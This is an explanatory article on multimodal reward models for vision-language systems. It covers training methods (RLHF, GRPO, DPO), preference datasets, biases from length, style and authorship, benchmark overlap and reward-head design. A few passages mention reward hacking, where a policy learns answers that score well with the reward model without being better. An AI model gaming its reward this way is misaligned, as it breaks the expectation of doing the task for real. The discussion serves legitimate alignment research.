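# Multimodal reward models for vision-language systems: training, benchmarks and the value of extra inference compute

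## What a multimodal reward model does

A multimodal reward model evaluates answers to prompts that contain an image or video. It takes the prompt and one or more candidate answers, and returns a score or a verdict. The answers come from vision-language models (VLMs), which take images or video together with text and respond in text. Developers use reward models to train VLMs, to choose among several answers before a user sees one, and to filter out bad training examples.

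*Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), by the Qwen Team at Alibaba, describes a typical VLM. A vision encoder turns the image into a grid of numerical features. A small network, the merger, compresses each two-by-two block of features into one visual token, and a large language model processes those tokens alongside the words of the question. Like any language model, the system then assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), draws one, and repeats.

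### Why next-token training falls short

Early training uses the same mechanism. Developers give the model an image with accompanying text and adjust the model so that this text becomes more probable. The model also learns any mistakes in the text, and *RLHF-V* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2023) found many. Captions scraped from the web mention things that are not in the picture. Language models write much of the instruction data from text annotations, without access to the image. Random cropping, a routine way of varying training images, can remove an object that the caption still mentions. Training on such pairs teaches the model to hallucinate, which here means to make statements about something that is not in the image or video.

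Cleaner data would help, but the language model is also biased toward familiar sentences. *When Words Speak Louder than Images* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a beach photo in which women play soccer and men play volleyball. Asked to complete "Some women are playing __ on the beach", a VLM may answer "volleyball" because the text alone suggests it. The researchers collected cases where a model guessed wrong from the text and was still wrong when given the image. In those cases, Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, correctly answered 92.9% of questions like whether soccer was being played at all, but only 16.1% of questions that required it to reject a false pairing, such as whether the women were playing volleyball. So the model often recognized what was in the image but still favored the more familiar sentence. The models tested are small, and the percentages may not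 carry over to larger ones. But most multimodal reward models are themselves VLMs with extra training, and there is no obvious reason why they wouldn't have the same problem.

*NoLan* (2026) found that a model's token probabilities with and without the image were closer together where the model hallucinated. *Evaluating Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models based on Context-Aware Object Similarities* (2025) reports that, in two cases, 20% and 16% of hallucinated objects were the ones that appeared most often in the training data alongside something the caption had already mentioned. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that training and evaluation both reward guessing over admitting uncertainty.

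An answer can also be true and of little use. *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a photo with a sign reading "Welcome to Houston, Texas". When asked where the photo was taken, LLaVA, an early open VLM, answered that it was taken at an airport. One remedy is to write more good answers for the model to imitate, but *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) notes that expert demonstrations are expensive and do not cover the diversity of what people prefer. Asking people to compare answers is cheaper, and Sun and colleagues put the cost of 10,000 human preferences at $3,000.

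Tasks with an answer key don't need a learned judge, since a program can check, for example, the final number in a maths problem. *A Survey of Generative Categories and Techniques in Multimodal Generative Models* (2025) reports that the developers of DeepSeek-R1, a text reasoning model, rewarded only correctness and format on such tasks. They avoided neural reward models there because of reward hacking, in which a model earns high scores without getting better. This approach left tasks without a reliable checker unresolved.

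Another photo from Sun and colleagues shows why. It contains a motorcycle with nobody on it, and the question asks for the gender of the person riding it. Take two answers, the first of them close to what LLaVA actually wrote:

- Answer A: "The person riding the motorcycle is a woman."
- Answer B: "No one is riding the motorcycle. It is standing at the side of the road."

Answer A contains a hallucinated rider. To grade such answers, a string-matching rule would need a list of every way to say that the seat is empty, and it could not grade a description of the scene. Developers therefore use automatic checkers for some prompts and reward models for others. *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a training run that sent verifiable prompts to a checker and general prompts to a reward model. The Qwen Team used a similar split, but its judge compared each answer with a reference answer,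 which most multimodal reward models don't have.

### Training a policy and choosing its answers

The model whose answers the reward model scores, selects or helps to train is called the policy. The oldest way to train one on preferences is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper that introduced InstructGPT, has three steps: fine-tune a model on demonstrations, train a reward model on human preferences between its outputs, then use the reward model's score as the reward in reinforcement learning. In the last step the policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) shifts the policy towards higher-scoring answers in limited steps. Sun and colleagues carried this over to images. Their policy maximises, on average,

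r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_init)

where x is the image and question, y the answer and r the reward model's score. The KL term measures how far the policy π has drifted from its starting point π_init, and β sets the price of drifting. The penalty is there because r only approximates human judgement, and a policy under enough pressure will find answers that score well and are bad.

PPO needs an additional network, the critic, to estimate how much reward to expect. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), which needs no critic. The policy writes a group of answers to one prompt, the reward model scores them all, and each answer's advantage is its score minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Four answers with scores of 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1 get advantages of about +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4, and training makes the first more likely and the last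 less so. Only differences within a group count, which suits a reward model that learned from comparisons. But scores of 0.51, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.49 yield the same advantages, so when the reward model barely distinguishes the answers, noise in its scores affects training as much as a real preference would.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops the reinforcement learning loop. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) starts from the observation that the best policy for a given reward implies that reward:

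r(x, y) = β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

Here π_ref is a frozen copy of the starting model. Z(x) depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one subtracts the reward of one answer from that of another to the same prompt. This leaves an ordinary training loss on preference pairs (a prompt with one chosen and one rejected answer). Training raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to that of the rejected one, with each measured against its probability under the frozen copy. DPO therefore needs no reward model during training, but it does need preference pairs. A reward model can supply them by scoring several answers sampled from the policy. A high scorer becomes the chosen answer and a low scorer the rejected one. *Unified Reward Model for Multimodal Understanding and Generation* (2025) describes this as a popular alternative to large-scale human labelling. The weakness,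 according to Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, is that the pairs stay fixed while the policy changes.

In best-of-N, the policy generates N answers to the same question, the reward model scores each, and the user gets the one with the highest score. This doesn't train the policy, so the result can never be better than the best of the N samples, and every question requires N generations plus the scoring.

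The same scores can clean a dataset. Zang, Dong and colleagues (2025) found in *InternLM-XComposer2.5-Reward* that training examples with low scores from their reward model tended to have hallucinations, empty answers or mismatched images. These uses place different demands on the reward model. A filter can be useful if it catches gross errors. Best-of-N needs the top-ranked answer to be right but can tolerate errors in ranking the rest. Reinforcement learning is the most demanding because the policy keeps moving towards answers unlike any in the reward model's training data.

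### The kinds of reward model

*Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025) and *VideoRewardBench* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) both sort reward models by the form of their output. The examples below apply each kind to the motorcycle question, using invented numbers and critiques.

A scalar reward model receives the photo, the question and one answer, and outputs one number. It might give answer A −1.3 and answer B 2.1. Only the gap means anything: training with the Bradley-Terry loss pushes the chosen answer's score above the rejected one's and fixes no zero point, so 2.1 does not by itself mean "good". Nor does the number reveal its grounds. Answer B is also the longer of the two, and a reward model that had merely learned to favour length would rank the pair correctly too. (Papers often call these models discriminative.)

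A generative judge writes its verdict as text. It usually receives the photo, the question, both answers and an instruction to compare them. It might write that answer B is better because answer A describes a woman on the motorcycle when the seat is empty. A short program then extracts the verdict. Any capable VLM can act as a judge with a suitable prompt. The 28 reward models that Zhang and colleagues tested include both general-purpose systems such as GPT-4o and VLMs trained as critics. A person can check the judge's written reasons against the photo, whereas a bare score gives no reasons. But if the judge also hallucinates the rider, it will argue just as fluently for answer A.

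A semi-scalar reward model combines the two. It takes the photo, the question and one answer, writes a critique ("the answer mentions a rider; the photo shows none"), and then predicts a score from the prompt, the answer and the critique. The score can be used directly in PPO or Best-of-N. The critique gives people some text to inspect, but the score may not follow from it.

How much of the answer each score covers is a separate choice. The three models above are outcome reward models, which judge the whole answer. A process reward model scores each step of a reasoning chain. Suppose answer A had come with its reasoning: there is a motorcycle at the roadside; a person is sitting on it; the person is a woman. An outcome reward model would return one low score. A process reward model might return 0.97, 0.04 and 0.05, which shows that the error begins at the second step, where the rider appears.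 Pan and colleagues point out that in reinforcement learning an outcome reward arrives only at the last token, so the algorithm has to infer which part of a long answer caused a low score.

Judging can also be pointwise, where the judge scores each answer separately, or pairwise, where it compares two answers and picks one. Scalar models are normally pointwise, while generative judges can do either, since they can be prompted to give a mark out of five or to choose between two answers. The choice matters little with two answers, but with eight, pointwise scoring takes eight runs and comparing every pair takes 28. Pairwise comparisons can also be inconsistent, since a judge may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. They can suffer from order bias too, where the judge favours an answer because it comes first or second. Pointwise judges avoid order bias but cannot compare the answers directly.

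### Pairwise accuracy and macro accuracy

The usual test of a reward model is pairwise accuracy, the share of labelled preference pairs in which the model gives the better answer, according to the label, a higher score. Random guessing would average 50%. The motorcycle pair counts as a success if answer B scores higher by any margin.

Test sets mix several kinds of question, and the proportions can determine a reward model's overall accuracy. Suppose a set has 1,000 pairs, with 800 about hallucination, 100 about general questions and 100 about reasoning, and a reward model gets 720, 50 and 55 of them right. Its overall accuracy is 82.5% (825 out of 1,000). Its macro accuracy, the average of the three category accuracies (90%, 50% and 55%), is 65%. Readers can't tell from the overall figure that the model does no better than chance on general questions. But macro accuracy is more affected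 by sampling noise, because it gives each category of 100 pairs the same weight as the category of 800.

*Learning What Matters* (2026) reports results on one image benchmark where the scalar model Skywork-VL-Reward leads Zang and colleagues' model by almost seven points in overall accuracy (72.98% to 66.16%), but the two are about level in macro accuracy (68.82% and 68.55%). Skywork-VL-Reward is much better on hallucination and much worse on general questions. The scores imply that hallucination makes up about six in ten pairs.

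### From text rewards to general-purpose judges

Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind introduced deep reinforcement learning from human preferences in 2017, and InstructGPT made it the standard method for text models. Sun and colleagues applied it to VLMs in September 2023 with LLaVA-RLHF, by their account the first successful adaptation. Their reward model started from the same VLM as the policy and sometimes failed to detect the policy's hallucinations, so they added human-written image captions to its input. On the motorcycle question, the trained policy no longer hallucinated a woman. It gave a long answer saying that the image did not provide enough information to determine the rider's gender, which still partly assumes there is a rider.

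Three months later, Yu and colleagues trained a model without a separate reward model. Annotators corrected the hallucinated segments in about 1,400 answers, and a variant of DPO gave those segments extra weight. Their main result, a 34.8% reduction in hallucination, matches the fall in object errors in their human evaluation, from 33.6% of answers to 21.9%. In total, 55.5% of the answers still contained at least one hallucination of any type, compared with 72.6% for LLaVA-RLHF.

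Both projects mainly targeted hallucination. In 2025, Zang and colleagues observed that most existing multimodal reward models either covered similarly narrow domains or were ordinary VLMs given an evaluation prompt. They trained a scalar model on preferences over text, images and video. Other general-purpose models followed within the year, but *BaseReward* (2025) found that basic choices, such as the structure of the layer that produces the score, had received little study. Meanwhile, developers began to train generative judges by reinforcement learning, often with GRPO. *MSRL* (2026), a recent example, does so in several stages.

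Li, Fan and Brantley (2026), in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, use no human preference labels. They keep the VLM frozen and train a small scoring head on comparisons generated by perturbation. Two heads trained on separate halves of the same perturbations tied on the benchmark but differed by 6.4 points at judging hallucinations. When they retrained the head on the policy's own answers, labelled by an automatic verifier, hallucination in the policy's captions fell by 5.1 points on CHAIR, which measures how often captions mention absent objects. The retrained head scored lower on every reward benchmark, however.

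## Collecting the preference data

A reward model learns whatever separates the chosen answers from the rejected ones in its training pairs. Developers hope it learns quality, but if the chosen answers also tend to be longer, or mostly come from one model, it can lower its training loss by learning those differences instead. Length is much easier to detect than an error about the image, such as a missing motorcyclist.

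*Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs* (2024) sorts preference datasets by how the preference arises. In some, a person or an AI model ranks answers that VLMs have written. In others, someone constructs one side of the pair by correcting a flawed answer or corrupting a good one. For questions with a known answer, a program can also separate right answers from wrong ones.

### Human labels

The simplest method is to show people two answers and ask which is better. For LLaVA-RLHF, crowdworkers chose the answer that matched the image better and contained fewer hallucinations. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) collected about 120,000 human comparisons for *MM-RLHF*. At LLaVA-RLHF's price of 30 cents each, these would cost $36,000, though the real figure is probably higher because the annotations are more detailed. WildVision gathers people's preferences between VLMs in real-world use rather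 than on a fixed list of test questions.

In RLHF-V, Yu and colleagues' annotators correct a model's answer, and the original becomes the rejected answer and the corrected version the chosen one. This spares annotators the difficulty of comparing two independently written answers, where they may have to weigh a wrong colour in one against a wrong count in the other. The average corrected answer has 64.4 words and 2.65 corrections. Objects account for 41.2% of the corrections, positions for 20.3% and numbers for 16.5%. But the corrections apply to particular models' answers, and *RLAIF-V* (2024) points out that their cost makes them hard to collect for every model. It found no answers from LLaVA 1.5 7B in the released RLHF-V data.

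Human labellers also disagree. For the test set in *Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), three doctoral students labelled each pair against a written criterion. The team discarded 23% of the items because the criterion was invalid, and then another 15% because the preferences conflicted. Crowdworkers who give only an overall preference probably don't agree more often than these students did.

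### AI labels

VLFeedback uses GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that accepts images, to rank the answers, which makes large datasets affordable. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *DT2IT-MRM*, drew 317,000 pairs from VLFeedback for a single experiment. They say the dataset's main weakness is that the judge gets no reference answer. If GPT-4V can't answer a question about a chart, there is little reason to trust its ranking of other models' answers. Proprietary judges also often favor an answer because of its position, which biases the labels.

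RLAIF-V splits an answer into atomic facts, and an AI model checks each one against the image, according to *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024). For example, "The person riding the motorcycle is a woman" would become questions such as "Is someone riding the motorcycle?" and "Is the rider a woman?". A small language model splits the answers and rewrites the facts as questions. *RLAIF-V* reports that collecting this small model's training examples and fine-tuning it took under two hours on a machine with eight A100 GPUs. Open VLMs supply the feedback, so the labels need no human work or proprietary judge.

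The released dataset has 83,132 pairs, but its labels are hard to predict. In Li and colleagues' *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, a 2B model fully fine-tuned on 15,000 of the pairs matched only 63.7% of held-out RLAIF-V labels. This is probably both because some differences between answers are subtle and because some labels are wrong. *DT2IT-MRM* attributes errors in the data to the limited ability of the open models that did the checking. Checking claims one by one also misses anything an answer leaves out.

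### Planted errors and known answers

POVID injects hallucinations into standard answers. The preference label takes little work to produce and is usually right, because the rejected answer is a damaged copy of the chosen one. Editing a single word of a caption by program takes even less work, though caption perturbations can leave a length artefact. Planted errors may also not look like the errors VLMs actually make.

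Answer keys avoid this because the wrong answers come from real models. A VLM answers a maths question several times, a program checks the final answers, and each right answer can form a pair with each wrong one. MMPR, built for the open InternVL models, uses this method at scale. But the program checks only the final answer. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a model that misreads the diagram and then guesses will be right a quarter of the time, and its reasoning goes into the dataset as the chosen answer. (Labels for single reasoning steps address this, and developers of generative judges also use tree search to produce training data.)

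### Mixing and filtering

Most recent reward models train on a mixture of datasets. *Skywork-VL Reward* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) started with three public sources: 113,000 examples from LLaVA-Critic with scores and rankings by GPT-4o, 80,000 text-only pairs, and RLAIF-V. A first pass removed identical pairs, pairs with very similar content, and pairs whose preference was ambiguous or uncertain when compared with GPT-4o's judgement, leaving about 200,000 pairs.

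They trained a temporary reward model on these pairs and used it to score the whole dataset. Where a chosen answer scored low, or barely above the rejected one, GPT-4o wrote a replacement. This second pass left 150,000 pairs. They then added human comparisons of answers to maths and science problems, bringing the total to about 190,000 pairs, around 70% of them with images.

Both passes have drawbacks. Near-ties are ambiguous training examples, as Wang and colleagues argue, but a reward model also has to rank answers of similar quality. *DT2IT-MRM* lists uniformly strong preferences as a fault because a model needs more of such data and tends to overfit to it. Replacing weak chosen answers with ones from GPT-4o gives many chosen answers its style without changing the rejected ones, so a reward model could learn to recognise that style.

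Jin and colleagues combined about 248,000 general preference pairs. About 133,000 of these compare answers about images, with 83,124 from RLAIF-V and 50,000 from OmniAlign-V-DPO, a set with open-ended questions and varied answer formats. The rest cover text and the generation of images and video. They added 69,000 pairs with a stated criterion. GPT-4o wrote a criterion that favoured one of the two answers, and three other models were used to filter out pairs whose label contradicted it. The general pairs keep the labels of their source datasets, so errors in RLAIF-V carry over.

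Without the criterion pairs, overall accuracy on the team's own benchmark fell from 65.4% to 58.7%. That benchmark always states a criterion, so the result is weaker evidence that the pairs help with ordinary preference judgements.

### Length, style and authorship

Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil Is in the Details*, found that the chosen answer is the longer one in 67.8% of RLHF-V pairs, 59.8% of VLFeedback pairs and 31.5% of POVID pairs. A reward model can therefore do fairly well on RLHF-V by preferring long answers and on POVID by preferring short ones, but either preference would lower its accuracy on the other dataset.

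Balancing the lengths of chosen and rejected answers helps only a little. The same researchers trained reward models without images and tested them on subsets in which the two answers were equally long, and accuracy dropped only slightly. In POVID, the injected hallucinations often add descriptive details unrelated to the question, and the models learned to associate such details with bad answers. When the researchers slightly modified both answers in an example, the reward model no longer preferred the correct one.

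Authorship causes a similar problem. For MM-RLHF, a fixed set of models answered each prompt, and the stronger models wrote many of the chosen answers, so a reward model can learn to recognize the style of strong models. An experiment in *DT2IT-MRM* fits this explanation. A reward model trained on 50,000 MM-RLHF pairs scored 94.7% on the 170-pair benchmark from the same project, but only 51.2%, about what guessing would give, on VL-RewardBench, a separate benchmark with 1,247 pairs. Differences in subject matter could also contribute to the gap.

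*Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* tests this more directly, using human captions as the chosen answers and the policy's own captions of the same images as the rejected ones. The resulting reward model scored 36% on Multimodal RewardBench, a benchmark of 4,711 released pairs. When choosing among captions from a policy, it picked more hallucinated ones in every setting tested. Human captions may well be more accurate on average, but the reward model had apparently learned to tell human captions from machine captions, which is useless when all the candidates come from a machine.

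### Pairs that don't need the image

Li, Wen and colleagues also tested directly whether reward models use the image. They trained scalar reward models from InternVL2-8B, an open VLM, on each of three datasets, with and without images. They then tested each model on held-out pairs from the same dataset, again with and without images. The table gives pairwise accuracy in per cent.

| Images in training | Images in the test | VLFeedback | POVID | RLHF-V |
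|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Yes | Yes | 87.1 | 100.0 | 87.0 |
| No | No | 85.4 | 99.5 | 85.5 |
| No | Yes | 86.2 | 99.8 | 84.0 |
| Yes | No | 82.5 | 98.8 | 84.3 |

Removing the images from both training and testing lowered scores by 1.2 points on average. This is surprising for RLHF-V, since its annotators looked at each image to make their corrections. The corrections evidently left patterns in the text that a model can detect without the image.

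A reward model can judge some answers correctly without the image, because a rambling or contradictory answer is bad whatever the image shows. Text-only preference data can teach the model to recognise such answers. When Jin and colleagues trained on text pairs alone, accuracy on image questions rose from 51.9% to 54.7%. High accuracy without the image therefore isn't necessarily a fault, and it is better to test whether what the model learned carries over to another dataset.

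Reward models trained with images on one of three preference datasets averaged 91.4% accuracy on that dataset and 68.1% on the other two. The model trained on POVID got all of its own test pairs right but only 47.8% on one of the other datasets. To see whether text shortcuts were responsible, Li, Wen and colleagues split each unfamiliar test set by whether a text-only reward model ranked the pair correctly. The models with access to images were on average 39.5 points less accurate on the pairs the text-only model got wrong than on those it got right. Some of those pairs are presumably harder or mislabeled, but a gap that large is hard to explain if the models were judging mainly from the image.

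Their remedy is to train two reward models side by side, one with images and one without, and to give each pair a weight:

w = L_text / (L_image + L_text)

L_text and L_image are the two models' Bradley-Terry losses on that pair. Suppose the model with images gives the chosen answer a 74% chance of being better, for a loss of 0.30. If the text-only model gives the chosen answer a 95% chance, its loss is 0.05 and the pair gets a weight of about 0.15. If the text-only model gives it only a 20% chance, its loss is 1.61 and the weight rises to 0.84. Training therefore concentrates on pairs where the text is misleading. Developers discard the text-only model after training, so judging takes no more compute than before.

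With this weighting, average accuracy rose from 68.1% to 78.5% on unfamiliar datasets and fell from 91.4% to 90.2% on familiar data. On MM-Vet, a test of general VLM ability, the policy scored 43.4 without selection. Best-of-64 selection with the ordinary reward model trained on RLHF-V lowered the score to 39.9, while selection with the reweighted version raised it to 44.5. The text-only model also does badly on pairs with wrong labels, so the method can give extra weight to some mislabeled pairs.

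### DT2IT-MRM: removing bias and correcting labels

*DT2IT-MRM*, from April 2026, tries to prevent these faults while making new pairs and then to repair existing datasets. The first part has five steps:

1. The researchers collect prompts that come with a reference answer.
2. They pick one VLM at random from a pool of six, and this VLM writes all the candidate answers to a prompt. The chosen and rejected answers then share an author.
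3. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from December 2025, receives all the candidates together with the reference answer. It writes its own answer first, then marks each candidate from 0 to 10 on six criteria, including accuracy and completeness. A weighted average gives the score.
4. If all the candidates score low, a randomly selected proprietary model writes a better one with the help of the reference answer. If all score high, the original VLM answers again from a noisy copy of the image.
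5. GPT-5.2 scores each candidate again, this time on its own. A pair stays only if both rounds of scoring put the two answers in the same order.

This gives 337,000 pairs. Step 4 reintroduces a difference in authorship for some of them, which is why the researchers vary the proprietary model.

*DT2IT-MRM* adds 133,000 pairs from datasets in which people compared two images generated from the same text prompt. Jin and colleagues had treated the text prompt as the answer and trained the reward model to score it higher when it was paired with the better image. *DT2IT-MRM* instead puts both images in the input and uses "Image 1 is better than Image 2" and the reverse as the competing answers. Because the images appear in random order, the text gives no clue to the label, and the reward model has to use the images. With 50,000 pairs, this version reached 63.1% across three benchmarks, compared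 with 53.0% for the earlier one.

In the second part, the researchers repair five public datasets. They first score every pair with several existing reward models to estimate how strongly the models agree with its label. Among the pairs where the models disagree with the label on balance, they flip the labels of the half with the strongest disagreement. They then keep every pair whose label agrees with their own reward model. For the rest, several VLMs compare the answers in both orders and vote, and the researchers remove the pair if the vote is tied. They train a new reward model on the enlarged set, use it to check the whole set again without the flipping step, and retrain. The first round covers RLAIF-V, POVID and VLFeedback, and the second covers WildVision-Battle and MM-RLHF.

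The ablations show what each addition did. The last column is accuracy over all 6,128 benchmark pairs.

| Training data | Pairs | VL-RewardBench | Multimodal RewardBench | MM-RLHF-RewardBench | All pairs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Candidates scored together (steps 1–3) | 355K | 74.7 | 76.4 | 77.1 | 76.1 |
| Adding better or worse answers (step 4) | 405K | 75.6 | 77.2 | 79.4 | 76.9 |
| Adding separate scoring (step 5) | 337K | 77.7 | 78.8 | 81.2 | 78.7 |
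| Adding the image comparisons | 470K | 79.1 | 79.3 | 84.7 | 79.4 |
| The 470K pairs plus five unrepaired datasets | 942K | 77.9 | 74.2 | 92.9 | 75.5 |
| The 470K pairs plus three repaired datasets | 869K | 82.1 | 79.4 | 82.4 | 80.0 |
| The 470K pairs plus five repaired datasets | 929K | 83.5 | 79.3 | 89.4 | 80.5 |

Step 5 removed 68,000 pairs and improved every score. Adding the unrepaired datasets doubled the amount of data but lowered overall accuracy by almost four points. After repair, which made the training set only 13,000 pairs smaller, adding them raised accuracy by 1.1 points instead. Most of the benefit of repair therefore seems to come from changing labels rather than removing pairs. The gain is still modest for roughly 460,000 additional pairs, and they made no difference on Multimodal RewardBench.

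The best score on MM-RLHF-RewardBench, unlike on the other two benchmarks, comes from the unrepaired mixture, which includes MM-RLHF's training data. The benchmark has only 170 pairs and may share a style with that data, so it is weak evidence about the effect of the repair.

The researchers also compared their pairs with equal numbers from public datasets. A reward model trained on 50,000 of their pairs scored 77.5% over all benchmark pairs, compared with 71.2% for one trained on 50,000 pairs from MM-RLHF. Their pairs also did better than those from RLAIF-V (78.5% to 73.2%), VLFeedback (78.9% to 72.7%) and MMPR (78.7% to 65.9%), in comparisons that used between 83,000 and 337,000 pairs. Increasing their own data from 50,000 to 337,000 pairs added just 1.2 points.

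It isn't clear how much of this advantage comes from removing bias. Some may come from using GPT-5.2, which is much newer than the judges behind the older datasets and had reference answers. Without reference answers, GPT-5.2 scored 74.1% when it judged the benchmarks directly, less than the reward model trained on its labels. The ablations begin with step 3, so they don't isolate the effect of having one model write all the answers, which is the main defence against learning style. The repair can also fail if the reward models share a bias. If they all favour long answers, they may flip a correct label on a short one, and they won't detect an error that they share with the original labels.

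### Overlap between RLAIF-V and VL-RewardBench

A reward model can also score well because its training data included test material. Li and colleagues, in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, checked for this by computing a 256-bit fingerprint of every training and test image. They counted two images as near-duplicates if their fingerprints differed by at most ten bits, and they also searched for identical prompts. RLAIF-V overlapped with 326 of VL-RewardBench's 1,247 pairs, about a quarter, and with 18 pairs in Multimodal RewardBench.

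On the 326 overlapping pairs, models fine-tuned on RLAIF-V scored 80%, against 60% to 64% for models not trained on it. The fine-tuned models' lead disappeared on the 921 clean pairs. A 2B model fine-tuned on RLAIF-V scored higher on the full benchmark than a small scoring head trained on edited captions (73.5% against 70.9%), but lower on the clean pairs (72.7% against 74.7%).

An advantage of 16 to 20 points on a quarter of the benchmark adds four or five points to the overall score, which is enough to change leaderboard rankings. Skywork-VL Reward and Omni-Reward were both trained on RLAIF-V, so its overlap with VL-RewardBench may have raised their scores. The size of any increase depends on which pairs their filters kept. *DT2IT-MRM* also uses RLAIF-V but removes training examples that overlap with the benchmarks.

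### Checks before training

A builder can look for most of these problems before paying for a large training run. The cheapest check is to measure how well a rule that ignores content predicts the labels, such as "choose the longer answer" or "choose the answer from the model that usually wins". If such a rule does much better than 50%, the builder should balance the pairs or have one model write both answers.

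The next step is to train a small reward model on the text alone. A person should then look at the images for the pairs it gets wrong, to tell which pairs need the image and which have the wrong label. The builder should also compare the text-only model with one that gets images, using pairs that another team made by another method. If the images don't improve accuracy on those pairs, collecting more training pairs like the current ones is unlikely to help.

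Labels need a check by hand as well. If about 20% of them are wrong, checking a random sample of 400 pairs will give the error rate to within about four percentage points. When an AI model made the labels, the builder can swap the order of the answers and count how often the verdict changes. The builder can also test the model on questions with known answers, since its rankings deserve little trust on the kinds of question it gets wrong. For answer-key pairs, the builder should use the sample to measure how often bad reasoning leads to a correct final answer.

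The last check is for images and prompts that overlap with the benchmarks. It should cover the final mixture, not just the datasets whose names suggest overlap. Jin and colleagues, for example, use RLAIF-V twice, once as general pairs and again as the source of almost 16,000 pairs with a written criterion.

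## Training a model that outputs a score

To predict the next token, a VLM first turns the image, the question and the text so far into a vector of a few thousand numbers, called the hidden state. Its last layer converts that vector into one number for every token in the vocabulary. To build a scalar reward model, developers replace this layer with a reward head, which converts the hidden state into a single number, the score. The new head's scores are arbitrary at first, and training on preference pairs makes them useful.

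### The Bradley-Terry loss

For each pair, the model scores the chosen answer and the rejected answer separately. The loss on the pair is

loss = −log σ(s_chosen − s_rejected)

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns the gap between the two scores into a probability that the chosen answer is better. The underlying model of paired comparisons comes from Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952.

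In the motorcycle question, if answer B (nobody is riding) scores 2.0 and answer A (a woman is riding) scores 1.0, the gap is 1.0. The preference probability is then σ(1.0) = 0.731, and the loss is −log 0.731 = 0.313. If the scores are reversed, the probability drops to 0.269 and the loss rises to 1.313.

Training raises B's score and lowers A's, with a gradient equal in size to one minus the probability the model assigns to B being preferred. With a score gap of 1.0, the gradient is 0.269 if the model ranks the pair correctly and 0.731 if it has the order wrong. At a correct gap of 4.0 it is only 0.018, so easy pairs soon have little effect on training. A mislabelled pair keeps producing a large gradient for as long as the model disagrees with the label, which is one reason label errors do so much damage.

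The loss depends only on the gap between the two answers' scores. Scores of 12.0 and 11.0 give the same loss as 2.0 and 1.0, and training could add 10 to the score of every answer about motorcycles and subtract 5 from the score of every answer about charts without changing the loss. A score is therefore only comparable with other scores for the same prompt. Li and colleagues add that a score has no stable meaning across versions of the reward model either. In practice, Zang and colleagues found that average scores differed between general, text-heavy and reasoning tasks.

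Filtering a dataset by score ignores this restriction. Very low scores can still indicate bad examples, because one network scores every prompt, but a single threshold will discard more examples from whichever kind of task scores low. A separate threshold for each kind of task is safer.

*BaseReward* tested fixing the zero point by adding a penalty of λ(s_chosen + s_rejected)², which pulls the two scores towards opposite sides of zero. Accuracy generally fell as λ rose from 0 to 0.1. Dividing each score by the logarithm of the answer's length, which is meant to counter a preference for long answers, didn't help either.

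### Choosing the head, the data and the backbone

Zang and colleagues use one of the simpler designs. They started from their own 7B VLM, froze the vision encoder and the small network that feeds its output to the language model, and trained the language model and the score head, which reads the average hidden state over all tokens. They also removed pairs in which the chosen answer was much longer than the rejected one.

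Their model scored 84.7% on the general questions in VL-RewardBench, where GPT-4o scored 49.1%. They attribute the gap to ties, since VLM judges often call the two responses equal, whereas two separately computed scores almost always differ. Ties can't fully explain the gap, because the main scalar heads that Li and colleagues trained on four sizes of Qwen3-VL scored only 42.0% to 47.5% on the same questions. The training data probably matters more.

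*BaseReward* varied the parts one at a time, mostly on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open VLM from Alibaba. On VL-RewardBench, a head with one linear layer scored 71.2%. The best head scored 76.5% and had two layers separated by SiLU, a smooth non-linear function. Heads with three, four and five layers scored 71.4%, 69.1% and 73.5%.

That five-point gain is probably an overestimate. The researchers also tried two layers with no activation function between them, which can express only what a single linear layer can. This version scored 0.5 points higher than the single layer on VL-RewardBench and 2.9 points higher on the small MM-RLHF-RewardBench, so differences of that size can come from the training run alone. *You Only Judge Once* (Yang, Ma et al., 2026) repeated the comparison on a different VLM and six benchmarks. SiLU again scored highest, but averaged 64.8% against 64.0% for a linear head. The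 two-layer head is a reasonable default because it adds almost no computation, but it won't make a weak reward model good.

The choice of training data made a larger difference. *BaseReward* trained a separate model on each of more than ten datasets, and some of the datasets were useless. The model trained on SHP, a text dataset with 348,000 pairs, scored 35.9% on VL-RewardBench, well below chance. Other text-only datasets did surprisingly well. Models trained on four of them scored between 68.5% and 71.4% on Multimodal RewardBench, compared with 65.3% for RLAIF-V and 69.8% for MMPR, which both contain images. *BaseReward* attributes this to the maths and safety examples in the text data.

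The order reverses on VL-RewardBench's hallucination pairs, where training on the same four text sets gave 58% to 63%, compared with 92.4% for RLAIF-V and 95.5% for MMPR. RLAIF-V's score is inflated by its overlap with the benchmark. Text pairs can teach a model to recognise a bad argument or an unsafe reply, but apparently not to check an answer against a picture. No dataset helped much with judging code, where the best result was 57.2%.

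Adding multimodal pairs to the text pairs, however, didn't improve accuracy on text benchmarks. Ordinary language models trained on the same text pairs did better on those benchmarks than the VLM. The researchers recommend a separate reward model for text-only prompts.

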